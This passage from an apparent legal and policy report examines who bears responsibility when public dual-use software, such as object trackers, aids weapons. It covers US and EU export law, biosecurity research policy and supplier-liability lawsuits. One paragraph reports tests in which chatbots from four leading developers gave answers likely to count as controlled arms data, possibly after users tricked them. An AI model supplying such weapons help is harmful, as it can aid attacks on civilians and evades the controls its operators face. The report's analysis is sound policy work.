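The panel did not decide whether the same protection covers object code, the compiled form that machines run. Its ruling also does not bind any court, because the appeals court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export a printed book chapter containing the code, but would need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also said the government may regulate what code makes a computer do, if it has a substantial interest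 and restricts no more speech than it needs to. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test.

A paper about a tracker is plainly speech, and the tracker's source code probably is too, at least in the states that *Junger* covers. Weights are much less certain. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether they are speech at all. They resemble object code, since a person who reads the 2.6 million numbers in YOLO11n learns almost nothing from them. But researchers study weights and release them so that colleagues can check and build on their results. A language model's weights may have a somewhat better claim to being speech than a detector's, because the language model produces text rather than bounding boxes.

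Even if weights are speech, the *Junger* test could allow the government to require a licence. The government would have to show that the harm is real and that the licence would materially reduce it. That would be difficult for a common detector, because foreign armies could download a similar one from another country. The availability of similar models could therefore be a strong legal defence for the developer, though it is a limited moral one. The government would have a better case for licensing a detector trained on one army's vehicles if nobody else had published one like it.

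Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech. The *Bernstein* panel's complaints suggest that these might be clear criteria, a deadline for officials and a quick route to a judge. These protections would not limit governments outside the United States.

### Publishing a tracker and helping someone use it

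The publication exclusion covers the software but not all of its developer's activities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) deals with the activities of US persons separately from items, so the rule on US persons can still apply when every program involved is public.

The State Department's arms rules go further. They require approval for a "defense service", which includes helping a foreigner design, build, modify or use a weapon, even if the American relies only on information in the public domain. The rule also applies to allies. An American firm can publish a tracker without a licence, and a Polish arms maker can download it, but an engineer from the firm needs approval to help fit it to a Polish loitering munition.

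European law is looser here. Article 8 of the EU's dual-use regulation controls technical assistance for the same military uses as Article 4, but normally only when it relates to listed items. The article also exempts the transfer of information in the public domain. It would therefore mostly not cover helping a military user with an unlisted public tracker. Separate EU sanctions do ban technical assistance with military goods for Russia.

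Free-speech law draws a similar line between publishing and helping. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even advice on settling disputes peacefully. The majority stressed that people could still speak and write independently, because the ban covered only help given to such a group or in coordination with it.

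Virgil Griffith, an American programmer, gave a talk on cryptocurrency in Pyongyang in 2019, and prosecutors charged him with conspiring to break the sanctions on North Korea. His lawyers argued that he had talked about publicly available information, but the judge let the case go ahead. He pleaded guilty in 2021 and was sentenced to more than five years in prison. Because of the plea, no appeals court ruled on the argument. Sanctions on North Korea are also unusually broad, so the case is only a rough guide to what would happen to someone who advised an ordinary army.

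Suppose an American maintains a public tracker and gets an email from a user who can't keep its boxes steady on a fast-moving drone. Fixing the fault in the next public release would help everyone and stay within the exclusion. Posting an answer on the project's public forum would probably count as publication too. A private reply is different because it reaches only one person. If that person has said the drone is an attack drone for a foreign army, the reply may well be a defense service. If the user hasn't mentioned a weapon and nothing else suggests one, the maintainer has little reason to suspect anything.

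A government can control assistance to a known military user even when the code is public. How much this achieves depends on whether weapon builders need the assistance. Much of the help they might need is already public in manuals, tutorials and forum posts. Ukrainian and Russian engineers have adapted public detectors, and no one has shown that they asked the developers for help.

General-purpose AI can also supply this kind of help. The Just Security article describes tests of models from four leading American developers, carried out with the Law Reform Institute and an expert on the arms rules. Every model answered simple questions with information that would probably count as controlled arms data in at least one category. The testers didn't build anything from the answers, so they couldn't confirm that the answers were right. The article concludes that the company running the model is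 probably the exporter, even if a user tricked the model, and that a private answer to one user isn't "published". A company that hosts a chatbot may therefore need a licence for advice that its engineers never saw. The article leaves open what happens when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, where no supplier can see the question or refuse to answer it.

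## How does oversight of dual-use life science assign responsibility, and has it worked?

Export controls depend on what a supplier knows about a customer, and they mostly don't cover published research. In the United States, oversight of risky biology starts before an experiment is done. The researcher has to judge whether it could cause serious harm, the university checks that judgement, and the funding agency can withhold money. This is the closest existing model for a duty on people who publish trackers, because it doesn't require anyone to identify a future wrongdoer. Officials have been rewriting the rules for more than twenty years, and there is still little evidence that the rules work.

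### Scientists review themselves

In 2001 an Australian team that was trying to make mice infertile accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and published the result. That autumn someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, set up a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink to consider how to keep biology from helping terrorists. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), is usually called the Fink report. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces later American policy back to it.

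The Fink report listed seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective, helping a pathogen spread or enabling it to infect new species. It recommended that universities' existing biosafety committees review these experiments and that scientists and journals keep deciding what to publish.

The government followed one of the recommendations in 2004 by creating the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that could only advise. The board defined "dual-use research of concern", and federal policy later adopted the definition almost unchanged. It covers research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat.

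This definition is close to a test of reasonable foreseeability, but the word "directly" narrows it. A general person detector would probably fall outside the definition, because a weapon builder has to adapt it first, while a detector trained on one army's vehicles might fall within it. For several years the distinction hardly mattered, because no federal rule required anyone to apply the definition.

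### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus MC university hospital in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his group had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, whose flu resembles the human illness. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached a similar result by a different method. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had funded both. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

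The government asked the advisory board to examine both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and the exact mutations. It had never given such advice before. Its members feared that a full account would let other laboratories repeat the work, and that a resulting pandemic could kill enormous numbers of people. Fouchier and others replied that health officials needed to know the mutations to watch for them in wild birds, and that vaccine researchers needed to know them too.

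The journals were willing to cut details from the papers if the government found a way to get those details to scientists with a good reason to see them. The government didn't find one, partly because a version for approved readers would have lost the export exemption for published work. A tracker loses the same exemption when its developer screens who can download it.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that it lasted until January 2013. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, made up largely of flu specialists, favoured full publication. The advisory board then read revised manuscripts, and Fouchier's now made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. At the end of March the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper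 and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

People still dispute why the board changed its mind, but the timing of its review was also a problem. By the time anyone asked whether the work was too dangerous, the viruses existed and Fouchier had described his at a conference. Officials then had to choose between allowing publication and trying to censor it. No federal rule had required NIH to weigh the risk of misuse before it paid for either study.

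### A licence to publish

The Dutch government used export law instead. The European Union's control list includes highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and the technology for developing them. The government held that Fouchier would be exporting that technology if he sent his manuscript to *Science* in Washington. He at first said he would publish without a licence, which could have led to a prison sentence, but then applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April 2012.

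Erasmus MC challenged the requirement anyway, because it didn't want its virologists to need permission for future papers. It argued that the work was exempt as "basic scientific research" and as information "in the public domain". In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments, holding that the research was not basic, because it had a practical aim, and that the information was not already public, because the group had used known techniques to arrive at something new. The European Society for Virology asked the European Commission to clarify the rules, fearing that other flu researchers would face the same requirement.

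In July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence. The Dutch government can therefore still ask for one in a similar case, and a scientist who refuses has no judgment to rely on.

The Dutch argument starts from a control list, so it would rarely apply to general trackers. But the Haarlem court's reasoning would count against the developers of a model made for a listed weapon, because almost every paper about a detector has a practical aim, and most combine known techniques to get a new result.

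### Four policies in twelve years

The White House issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern on 29 March 2012, as the advisory board was meeting to reconsider the flu papers. It required federal agencies to search the projects they funded for any that used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and involved one of seven kinds of experiment, much like those in the Fink report. A second policy, in 2014, required researchers to take the first step by telling their university if they worked with a listed agent. A university committee then decided whether the work was of concern.

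Neither policy fully addressed the worry, raised by the flu papers, that scientists might create a new pandemic strain. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and most of it is routine. In October 2014 the government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to people. Two accidents at federal laboratories that summer had added to the concern. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had sent live anthrax to another laboratory, believing it was dead, and researchers at the Food and Drug Administration had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room.

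According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the pause led to a review of the risks and benefits, then to new White House guidance in January 2017. Later that year, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, adopted a framework based on the guidance and lifted the pause at the same time. The framework applied to research that officials reasonably anticipated would "create, transfer, or use" a pathogen with pandemic potential that had been made more transmissible or more deadly. An agency that wanted to fund such a project had to send it to a group of officials from across the department, who considered, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question.

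In May 2024 the White House merged all of this into one policy with a longer list of agents. COGR, an association of research universities, told members to expect "a substantial increase" in the projects their committees would have to evaluate. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter rules, gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about individual projects, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it, and the replacement took more than fourteen months.

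| Policy | Research covered | Who had to spot the risk | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 agents, seven kinds of experiment | Funding agencies | Funding agencies |
| 2014 | The same | Researchers | University committees, then the funder |
| 2017 | Enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential | Funding agencies | A group of HHS officials |
| 2024 | A longer list, plus pandemic pathogens | Researchers | University committees, then the funder and, for the riskiest work, its department |
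| 2026 | Any biological agent, judged by consequences | Researchers and their institutions | University committees, then one independent federal body |

### What the 2026 policy requires

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research on any biological agent falls under the ban if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and bringing back an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. Research that only might lead to such an outcome can still get funding after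 review.

The policy also bars federal funding for life science in countries the government designates as of concern, and for work elsewhere abroad by designated people or institutions.

A proposal that might qualify goes through these steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the work meets either definition and confirms the decision in writing.
2. The researcher and a university committee of at least five experts write an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
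3. A named university official certifies the application as accurate, under penalty of law.
4. If the agency is considering the project, the university supplies a full assessment and a plan to keep the experiment from becoming banned research.
5. A single independent body for the whole government makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the agency decides.

If work that has already been funded is found to meet the banned definition, the researcher must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose current grants and be barred from new federal life-science funding for up to five years. Grant agreements must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly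 lies to get federal money.

Under the 2017 framework, officials could approve the enhancement of a dangerous virus if the benefits were large enough and no safer method would do. The 2026 plan in step 4 has to ensure that no such enhancement happens. But a footnote still directs researchers to weigh the benefits of work that contributes to medical treatments, so it isn't clear whether large enough benefits could exempt a project from the ban.

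The policy's text describes a move from a list to a "risk-based approach". A list is easy to apply but has to be kept up to date, which can be disruptive in an emergency. GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined another federal list, of pathogens that laboratories may hold only under strict rules. In GAO's *HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2023), officials explained that listing the virus that causes COVID-19 would have burdened hospitals and testing laboratories with inspections and reports during the pandemic. HHS could waive those requirements for 60 days at most. A rule based on the consequences of research covers a new virus immediately, but it requires each researcher to predict those consequences.

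That prediction can determine whether the government may fund a project. Suppose a university laboratory plans to expose seasonal flu virus to a new drug, before doctors start prescribing it, to learn whether the virus could become resistant. Drug resistance is one of the seven outcomes, and the committee could reasonably reach any of three conclusions. If it decides that the laboratory "seeks" resistance and that a resistant strain could put many people in hospital, the government can't fund the work. If it decides that resistance is only a possibility, the project goes to the independent body. If it thinks the consequences would be minor because other drugs still work, neither rule applies.

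Under the policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome when experts in the field would expect that outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood". A result that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. This threshold is much lower than the "high probability" in American export rules, and it doesn't depend on knowing a customer. But the policy doesn't define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates banned research from research that needs a review.

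The policy doesn't ban purely computational work, including models that design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. The ordinary rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make what the model designed. In the terms used for trackers, the duty falls on the integrator who turns a design into an organism, not on the model's developer. The White House will convene a group of officials to monitor AI in biology, so the exemption may not last.

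### What agencies have issued since

The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the independent body and 120 days to tell universities how to comply, although its opening pages allow 180 days for that guidance. Counted from 20 July, the 90-day and 120-day deadlines fell on 18 October and 17 November 2026.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, repeated the deadlines and kept projects NIH had already flagged on hold until the agency's own requirements were ready. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for agency guidance. In early December ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, wrote that a federally funded research centre would run the independent body, with "additional details" to follow. The ban therefore appears to have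 been in place before the review meant to separate banned from permitted research.

Agencies have moved faster on related rules. On 19 August NIH published a draft biosafety policy that would extend its laboratory guidelines from engineered genetic material to all biohazards (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). On 13 November it told grant recipients that, from 13 July 2027, they must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, which means checking what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. The same requirement applies from 11 October 2027 to machines that make DNA and RNA in the laboratory. A supplier can still ignore the policy, but it will lose customers who have federal grants.

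### Four projects reviewed, and more than 40 suspended

ASPR's *Research Reviews* reports that the HHS group reviewed four projects under the 2017 framework, all of which had already passed NIH's ordinary scientific review.

The group approved the first two projects in 2018, with changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. One studied how H7N9 bird flu could spread through the air, and the other studied how bird flu viruses spread among mammals. NIH had first funded both after a scientific review in 2013, but the 2014 pause forced the laboratories to spend the money on other work. The laboratories received the money for the original experiments in 2019. The group refused the parts of the other two projects, from 2019 and 2024, that involved enhanced pathogens. NIH funded the rest of the 2019 project and none of the 2024 one.

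The group turned down half of the projects it reviewed, but it reviewed very few. A project reached the group only if the funding agency referred it, and GAO found that HHS had never explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant in the criteria for referral. Officials could interpret the phrase differently, so HHS could not be sure that it was reviewing every proposal it should. GAO recommended a written standard, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with two of GAO's three recommendations. The group may also have reviewed few projects because very few scientists wanted to do such work, or because some dropped their plans when they expected a review, but nobody counts the proposals that scientists decide not to write.

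In 2025 the government targeted far more research. After Trump's order, NIH told its staff and grant recipients to identify dangerous gain-of-function projects so that it could end or suspend them (NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025)). Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended grants, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, and cited a letter in which NIH's deputy director flagged 172 more. Together that makes over 210 projects, more than fifty times as many as HHS had reviewed under the 2017 framework.

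Some of this gap comes from the wider definition, but the choice of projects suggests that the search was too broad. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, puts the number of suspended projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, which roughly matches the campaigners' count. Scientists don't usually regard tuberculosis as a pandemic threat, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Other suspended projects studied antibodies and used no pathogen, according to the same article. In a joint letter led by the American Society for Microbiology, scientific groups objected that the suspended work was already under close scrutiny.

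Neither episode shows whether oversight has prevented an accident or an attack, because a prevented event cannot be observed and a laboratory-made pandemic would be rare even without rules. But the same country, using similar lists of worrying outcomes, found four projects to review in seven years and then more than 200 to question in a few months. At least one of those searches must have picked out far too few projects or far too many.

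### Staff who could not apply the rules

Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop in Reno in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers, about seven months before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The participants supported its aims but found the text wordy and hard to follow, with key terms undefined and no explanation of what inspections would involve. One said that the people in charge of applying the policy "literally don't know how to apply this". They expected universities to interpret the rules differently and complained that the policy added work without funding.

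The organisers recruited participants by invitation, and the participants were judging a document, not a working system. Biosafety staff also have an interest in clearer rules and bigger budgets. But GAO, which had no such interest, had found the same fault in the 2017 wording.

Unclear rules matter more when the person who wants to do the experiment makes the first judgement. Gillum and colleagues cite research by Basbug and others, who found that senior scientists with high status often resist safety requirements. The 2026 policy partly addresses this by allowing the independent body to audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their work isn't risky. Under the 2017 framework, the HHS group waited for agencies to send it projects. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote that agencies would no longer be assessing their own work.

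People who otherwise disagree have criticized the new wording. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch says the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general. She also points out that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict the results. ASM argues that the banned categories are broad enough to hamper the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that he would rather see money spent on safe facilities and training.

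Gronvall's point about prediction is weaker than it looks, since the policy depends on what experts would expect, not on what will happen. Her worry that the policy will discourage research is harder to answer. A researcher who wrongly declares an experiment safe risks losing funding for five years, while one who reports a doubtful experiment may wait months for a decision, so the easiest course is to study something else. That is a good result if the experiment was dangerous, but the policy's wording doesn't reliably separate dangerous experiments from routine work on drug resistance, which it would be bad to discourage.

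### Duties that come with public money

Every version of the policy has relied on conditions the government attaches to its grants. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined parts of two variants of the COVID-19 virus. When critics asked why no federal agency had reviewed the experiment, university officials said the rules didn't cover it because it wasn't federally funded, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

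The 2026 policy closes part of that gap. A university that takes federal life-science money must now also look for risky work among its privately funded projects and report it every year. The policy only encourages institutions that take no federal money to run equivalent checks, though ignoring them may count against a future application. The government acknowledges that it would need a new law to stop dangerous gain-of-function research everywhere. The rules on synthetic DNA have the same limit. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend screening to other buyers.

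Funding conditions have several advantages. A funder can ask questions before the work begins, when plans are easy to change, and a researcher can refuse the conditions by doing without the money. Because the government isn't forbidding anyone to publish, the conditions raise far fewer First Amendment problems than a licence would. They also suit risky virology fairly well, because the work needs expensive laboratories and governments provide much of the money.

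Conditions on research grants would suit tracking software less well than life science. Anyone with a consumer graphics card can train a detector, and companies pay for many of the most widely used models. The conditions would bind a university group that builds a tracker with public money, but not Meta when it releases SAM 3 or Ultralytics when it releases the next YOLO.

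## Can victims hold the maker of a component liable in court?

Victims can rarely hold the maker of a component liable in court. Courts have held suppliers responsible mainly when the supplier knew who the customer was and what the customer meant to do, and a developer who posts a tracker online normally knows neither. No known judgment holds the developer of a general tracker liable for a weapon that someone else built with it.

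Victims still have reasons to sue component makers. Export controls and conditions on research grants apply before anyone gets hurt and don't provide compensation afterwards. Victims usually can't collect damages from the people who launched the weapon either. The families of the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia have little hope of collecting from the Russian army, whereas a supplier in New York has money and can be sued in a local court.

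### Two suppliers who knew

Bruno Tesch's firm in Hamburg sold Zyklon B, a pesticide for fumigating ships, warehouses and barracks. The SS used it to murder about a million people, most of them Jews. In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said the court had to be sure that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied the gas, and that the accused knew it was being used to kill people.

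The main question at trial was what the accused knew, because the product had an ordinary use. A former bookkeeper testified to having read a travel report in which Tesch described proposing the gas to army officers as a way to kill people. Tesch denied it. The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death and acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate had advised that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew, if he could neither influence the deliveries nor stop them. A junior engineer at a software company could make the same argument today.

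Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. Textile printers use this chemical, but it can also be converted into mustard gas in one step, and Iraq used mustard gas against Iranians and its own Kurdish citizens. A court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005, and after two appeals his sentence was sixteen and a half years. He said he had thought the chemical was for textiles, but the judges pointed to misleading shipping papers and to sales that continued after governments had restricted exports. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the evidence didn't show that he knew the Iraqi leadership intended to destroy the Kurds as a group. In 2013 a Dutch civil court ordered him to pay €25,000 each to a group of victims.

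Both men sold ordinary chemicals, so these cases rule out the defence that a product is dual-use. But each man supplied a particular customer and knew about that customer's crimes. Even a developer who fine-tunes a detector for an arms maker may not meet that test, because making weapons for a lawful war isn't a crime. The developer would have to know, or consciously accept, that the buyer would use the weapon unlawfully.

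### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China's Communist Party outlawed in 1999, sued the American network company Cisco in California in 2011. They alleged that the party wanted a national system, called the Golden Shield, to track them online, and that Chinese engineers lacked the skills to build it. Cisco allegedly competed for the contract, promised in its Chinese marketing to support the campaign against Falun Gong, and had engineers in San Jose design software that recognised members by their patterns of internet use. It allegedly added video surveillance with facial recognition later. The plaintiffs said officials used the stored information to find them and to pressure them under torture. Cisco has denied tailoring its equipment for repression.

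No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true, because Cisco asked for the case to be dismissed at the outset, when judges assume that they are and ask only whether the law offers a remedy. A trial court dismissed the suit in 2014, and an appeals court revived most of it in 2023. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), decided on 23 June, ended the claims under both laws the plaintiffs relied on.

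One was the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for wrongs "committed in violation of the law of nations". In 2004 the Supreme Court had said that judges could occasionally recognise new kinds of claim under it. The justices now held, by six votes to three, that judges can't recognise any new ones. Justice Barrett wrote that such cases always touch on foreign policy and that the Constitution leaves it to Congress to create rights to sue. The ruling doesn't affect claims for three offences that lawyers already recognised in the eighteenth century: piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct.

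The other law, the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, lets a victim sue an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. Barrett read that word as requiring a causal link between torturer and victim, which excludes helpers who are a step or more removed. Eight of the nine justices agreed with the result, including Justices Jackson and Kagan, who dissented on the older statute and rejected part of the reasoning here.

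Justice Sotomayor dissented on both laws. She argued that a suit against an American company for work done in California would do little harm to relations with China, since the United States had condemned the persecution for years and China had not objected to the case. She also noted that only about 300 suits had been filed under the 1789 statute by 2022, which is a good reason to doubt fears of a flood of litigation. On the torture law, she asked whether a company that equips a torture chamber doesn't "subject" people to what happens there. That is a natural reading of the word, though Congress has named aiding and abetting in other laws when it wanted to cover it.

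The decision gives suppliers no guidance on how to behave, because the result would have been the same even if Cisco had admitted every allegation. It closes the main federal route for foreign victims of surveillance or weapons to sue American suppliers under international law. They can still bring ordinary claims, such as negligence, under state or foreign law. A separate statute lets Americans hurt by terrorism sue for aiding and abetting, and Congress could extend that right to others.

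Prosecutors in other countries can also act. In 2021 French investigating judges placed executives of Amesys under formal investigation for complicity in torture. The company had sold an internet surveillance system to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya.

### When selling counts as helping

The leading American case on aiding other people's wrongs is *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). On 1 January 2017, a gunman from the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, alleging that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their sites to recruit and raise money. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim.

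They built on an older case about a burglar, Bernard Welch, who killed a man during a break-in. His partner, Linda Hamilton, wasn't there and apparently knew nothing of the killing, but for years she had kept the accounts for his sales of stolen goods. An appeals court held her liable for the death. It asked whether she was generally aware of her part in something illegal and whether she had knowingly given substantial help, and it judged how substantial the help was by six factors:

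- the nature of the wrongful act
- the amount of help
- whether the helper was present
- the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer
- the helper's state of mind
- how long the help lasted

Courts weigh knowledge and help together, so the more a person helped, the less proof of knowledge a court may need to hold them liable.

The social media companies knew that ISIS used their sites, but they treated it like any other user, and nobody alleged that the gunman had used the sites to plan the attack. The justices warned that without a limit on liability, "ordinary merchants could become liable for any misuse of their goods". They said a supplier could still be liable if it serves a terrorist group in an unusual way or sells it especially dangerous goods.

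The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to guns in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico alleged that American manufacturers knew some dealers were supplying its drug cartels and sold to those dealers anyway. Justice Kagan's unanimous opinion, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), holds that a company doesn't become an accomplice merely by knowing that some bad actors misuse its products. The manufacturers sold to everyone on the same terms, and SCOTUSblog reports that Kagan found Mexico's account showed "indifference" rather than "assistance".

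Kagan contrasted them with the drug wholesaler in Direct Sales, a 1943 case. The wholesaler had sold a doctor in a small South Carolina town thousands of morphine tablets a month, more than any honest country practice could use. It knew from the size of the orders what he was doing, and it encouraged him to buy more by offering discounts for large orders.

A general tracker looks much more like a social network than like that morphine business. The invented tracker had a million downloads, 50 of them by weapon builders. Its developer gave every user the same help, wasn't present at any killing, had no relationship with the builders and knew only that some such people probably existed. At most one of the six factors, the seriousness of the wrong, would count against the developer.

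A serious objection to this line of cases is that if a company is safe as long as it treats everyone alike, it is better off not looking too closely at its customers. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), starts from the point that companies have little incentive to reduce harm to outsiders when the activity that causes it is profitable, and that tort law can change this by making them pay. But gun makers also have special legal protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), Congress passed the act in 2005 after cities such as Chicago had sued the industry, and it blocks most suits over criminal misuse of a gun, including simple negligence claims. Nothing similar protects the makers of antennas, chips or tracking software, so victims can at least argue that the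 maker was careless.

### Ubiquiti's antennas

Five Ukrainian families sued Ubiquiti, a New York company, in a federal court in Manhattan on 11 August 2026 (*Kovalenko et al. v. Ubiquiti Inc*). Ubiquiti makes radio bridges, antennas that connect devices up to 100 km apart. The plaintiffs allege that Russian units use them to send drone video to the commanders who choose targets. One plaintiff, Diana Kovalenko, was driving through Kherson with her husband in September 2024 when a drone dropped a bomb through their windscreen, killing him and maiming her.

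The plaintiffs make eight claims under New York law. The main one is negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it, such as car keys to a drunk person. The others are public nuisance, defective design, negligent design, negligent infliction of emotional distress, and aiding and abetting three kinds of deliberate harm. The plaintiffs want more than $75 million in compensation, punitive damages, and an order requiring Ubiquiti to add a way to disable its devices in Russia and occupied Ukraine.

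Their evidence of what Ubiquiti knew is far more specific than Mexico's. Ubiquiti's chief executive told investors in 2014 that other distributors "more than likely move some products into Russia". The devices contact Ubiquiti's servers for updates and report which city they are in, and Ubiquiti allegedly kept sending updates to devices in Russia until about September 2025. One Kazakh company that supplied a Russian dealer was founded eight days after the American export ban. Ubiquiti had already paid $504,225 in 2014 to settle a US Treasury case over goods that reached Iran.

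Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. According to the plaintiffs, Russian customs recorded $28 million of Ubiquiti imports in the 26 months after the February 2022 invasion, 66% more than in the 26 months before. They say that equals more than 150,000 radio bridges, but Ubiquiti also sells other equipment. The rise shows widespread evasion of the ban, but it doesn't show that headquarters arranged it. The plaintiffs also cite a January 2026 investigation by Hunterbrook Media. In *Ubiquiti*, Ahn, Spendley and colleagues disclose that an affiliated fund had bet against the company's shares and that an affiliated law business was discussing possible suits for Ukrainian victims. These interests don't make the investigation wrong, but they are a good reason to wait for documents from Ubiquiti's own files.

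In their most far-reaching claims, which concern design, the plaintiffs argue that a safe radio bridge would have had a remote off switch, and point out that in February 2026 SpaceX deactivated Starlink terminals used by Russian forces. If a court accepted this argument, a product could be defective because its maker can't stop an enemy army from using it. Ubiquiti could have added such a switch cheaply, since it already sends updates to its devices. The developer of an open-weight model could not do the same, because it has no connection to copies of the model.

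When TechRadar's *Ubiquiti sued by Ukrainian families* reported the case, the company had not commented, and no American or European authority had charged it. Its lawyers will probably cite *Hamilton v. Beretta*, a 2001 decision by New York's highest court. Relatives of people killed with illegally obtained handguns had sued the manufacturers for careless marketing. The court held that the manufacturers owed them no duty, because too many people stood between the manufacturers and the killers, and the families hadn't shown that different marketing would have kept the guns out of the wrong hands. But it suggested that a manufacturer might owe a duty if it had reason to know which distributors were feeding the illegal market. The Ubiquiti plaintiffs have tried to make the case that the *Hamilton* plaintiffs lacked, by naming distributors and alleging that the company kept supplying them.

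The plaintiffs also have to connect the antennas to their own injuries. They describe the antennas as a "substantial factor" in Russia's whole campaign of drone attacks on civilians. The *Twitter* decision is an obstacle to the aiding claims because it requires that a defendant helped with the particular wrong, unless the help was so systematic that it reached every act of the group. The decision interprets a federal statute, so it doesn't bind a judge on New York law, but it draws on the same long-standing principles and any defendant would cite it.

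### Chips in Russian drones

Other Ukrainian victims have sued Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser in Texas over chips found in Russian weapons. Their lawyer, Mikal Watts, initially filed for 15 families, according to the Kyiv Independent. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of continuing to deal with distributors that had public links to sanctioned businesses. They cite a 2023 study that found 174 foreign components in Russian military drones, 36 of them from Texas Instruments or AMD's subsidiary Xilinx (Euronews, 2025).

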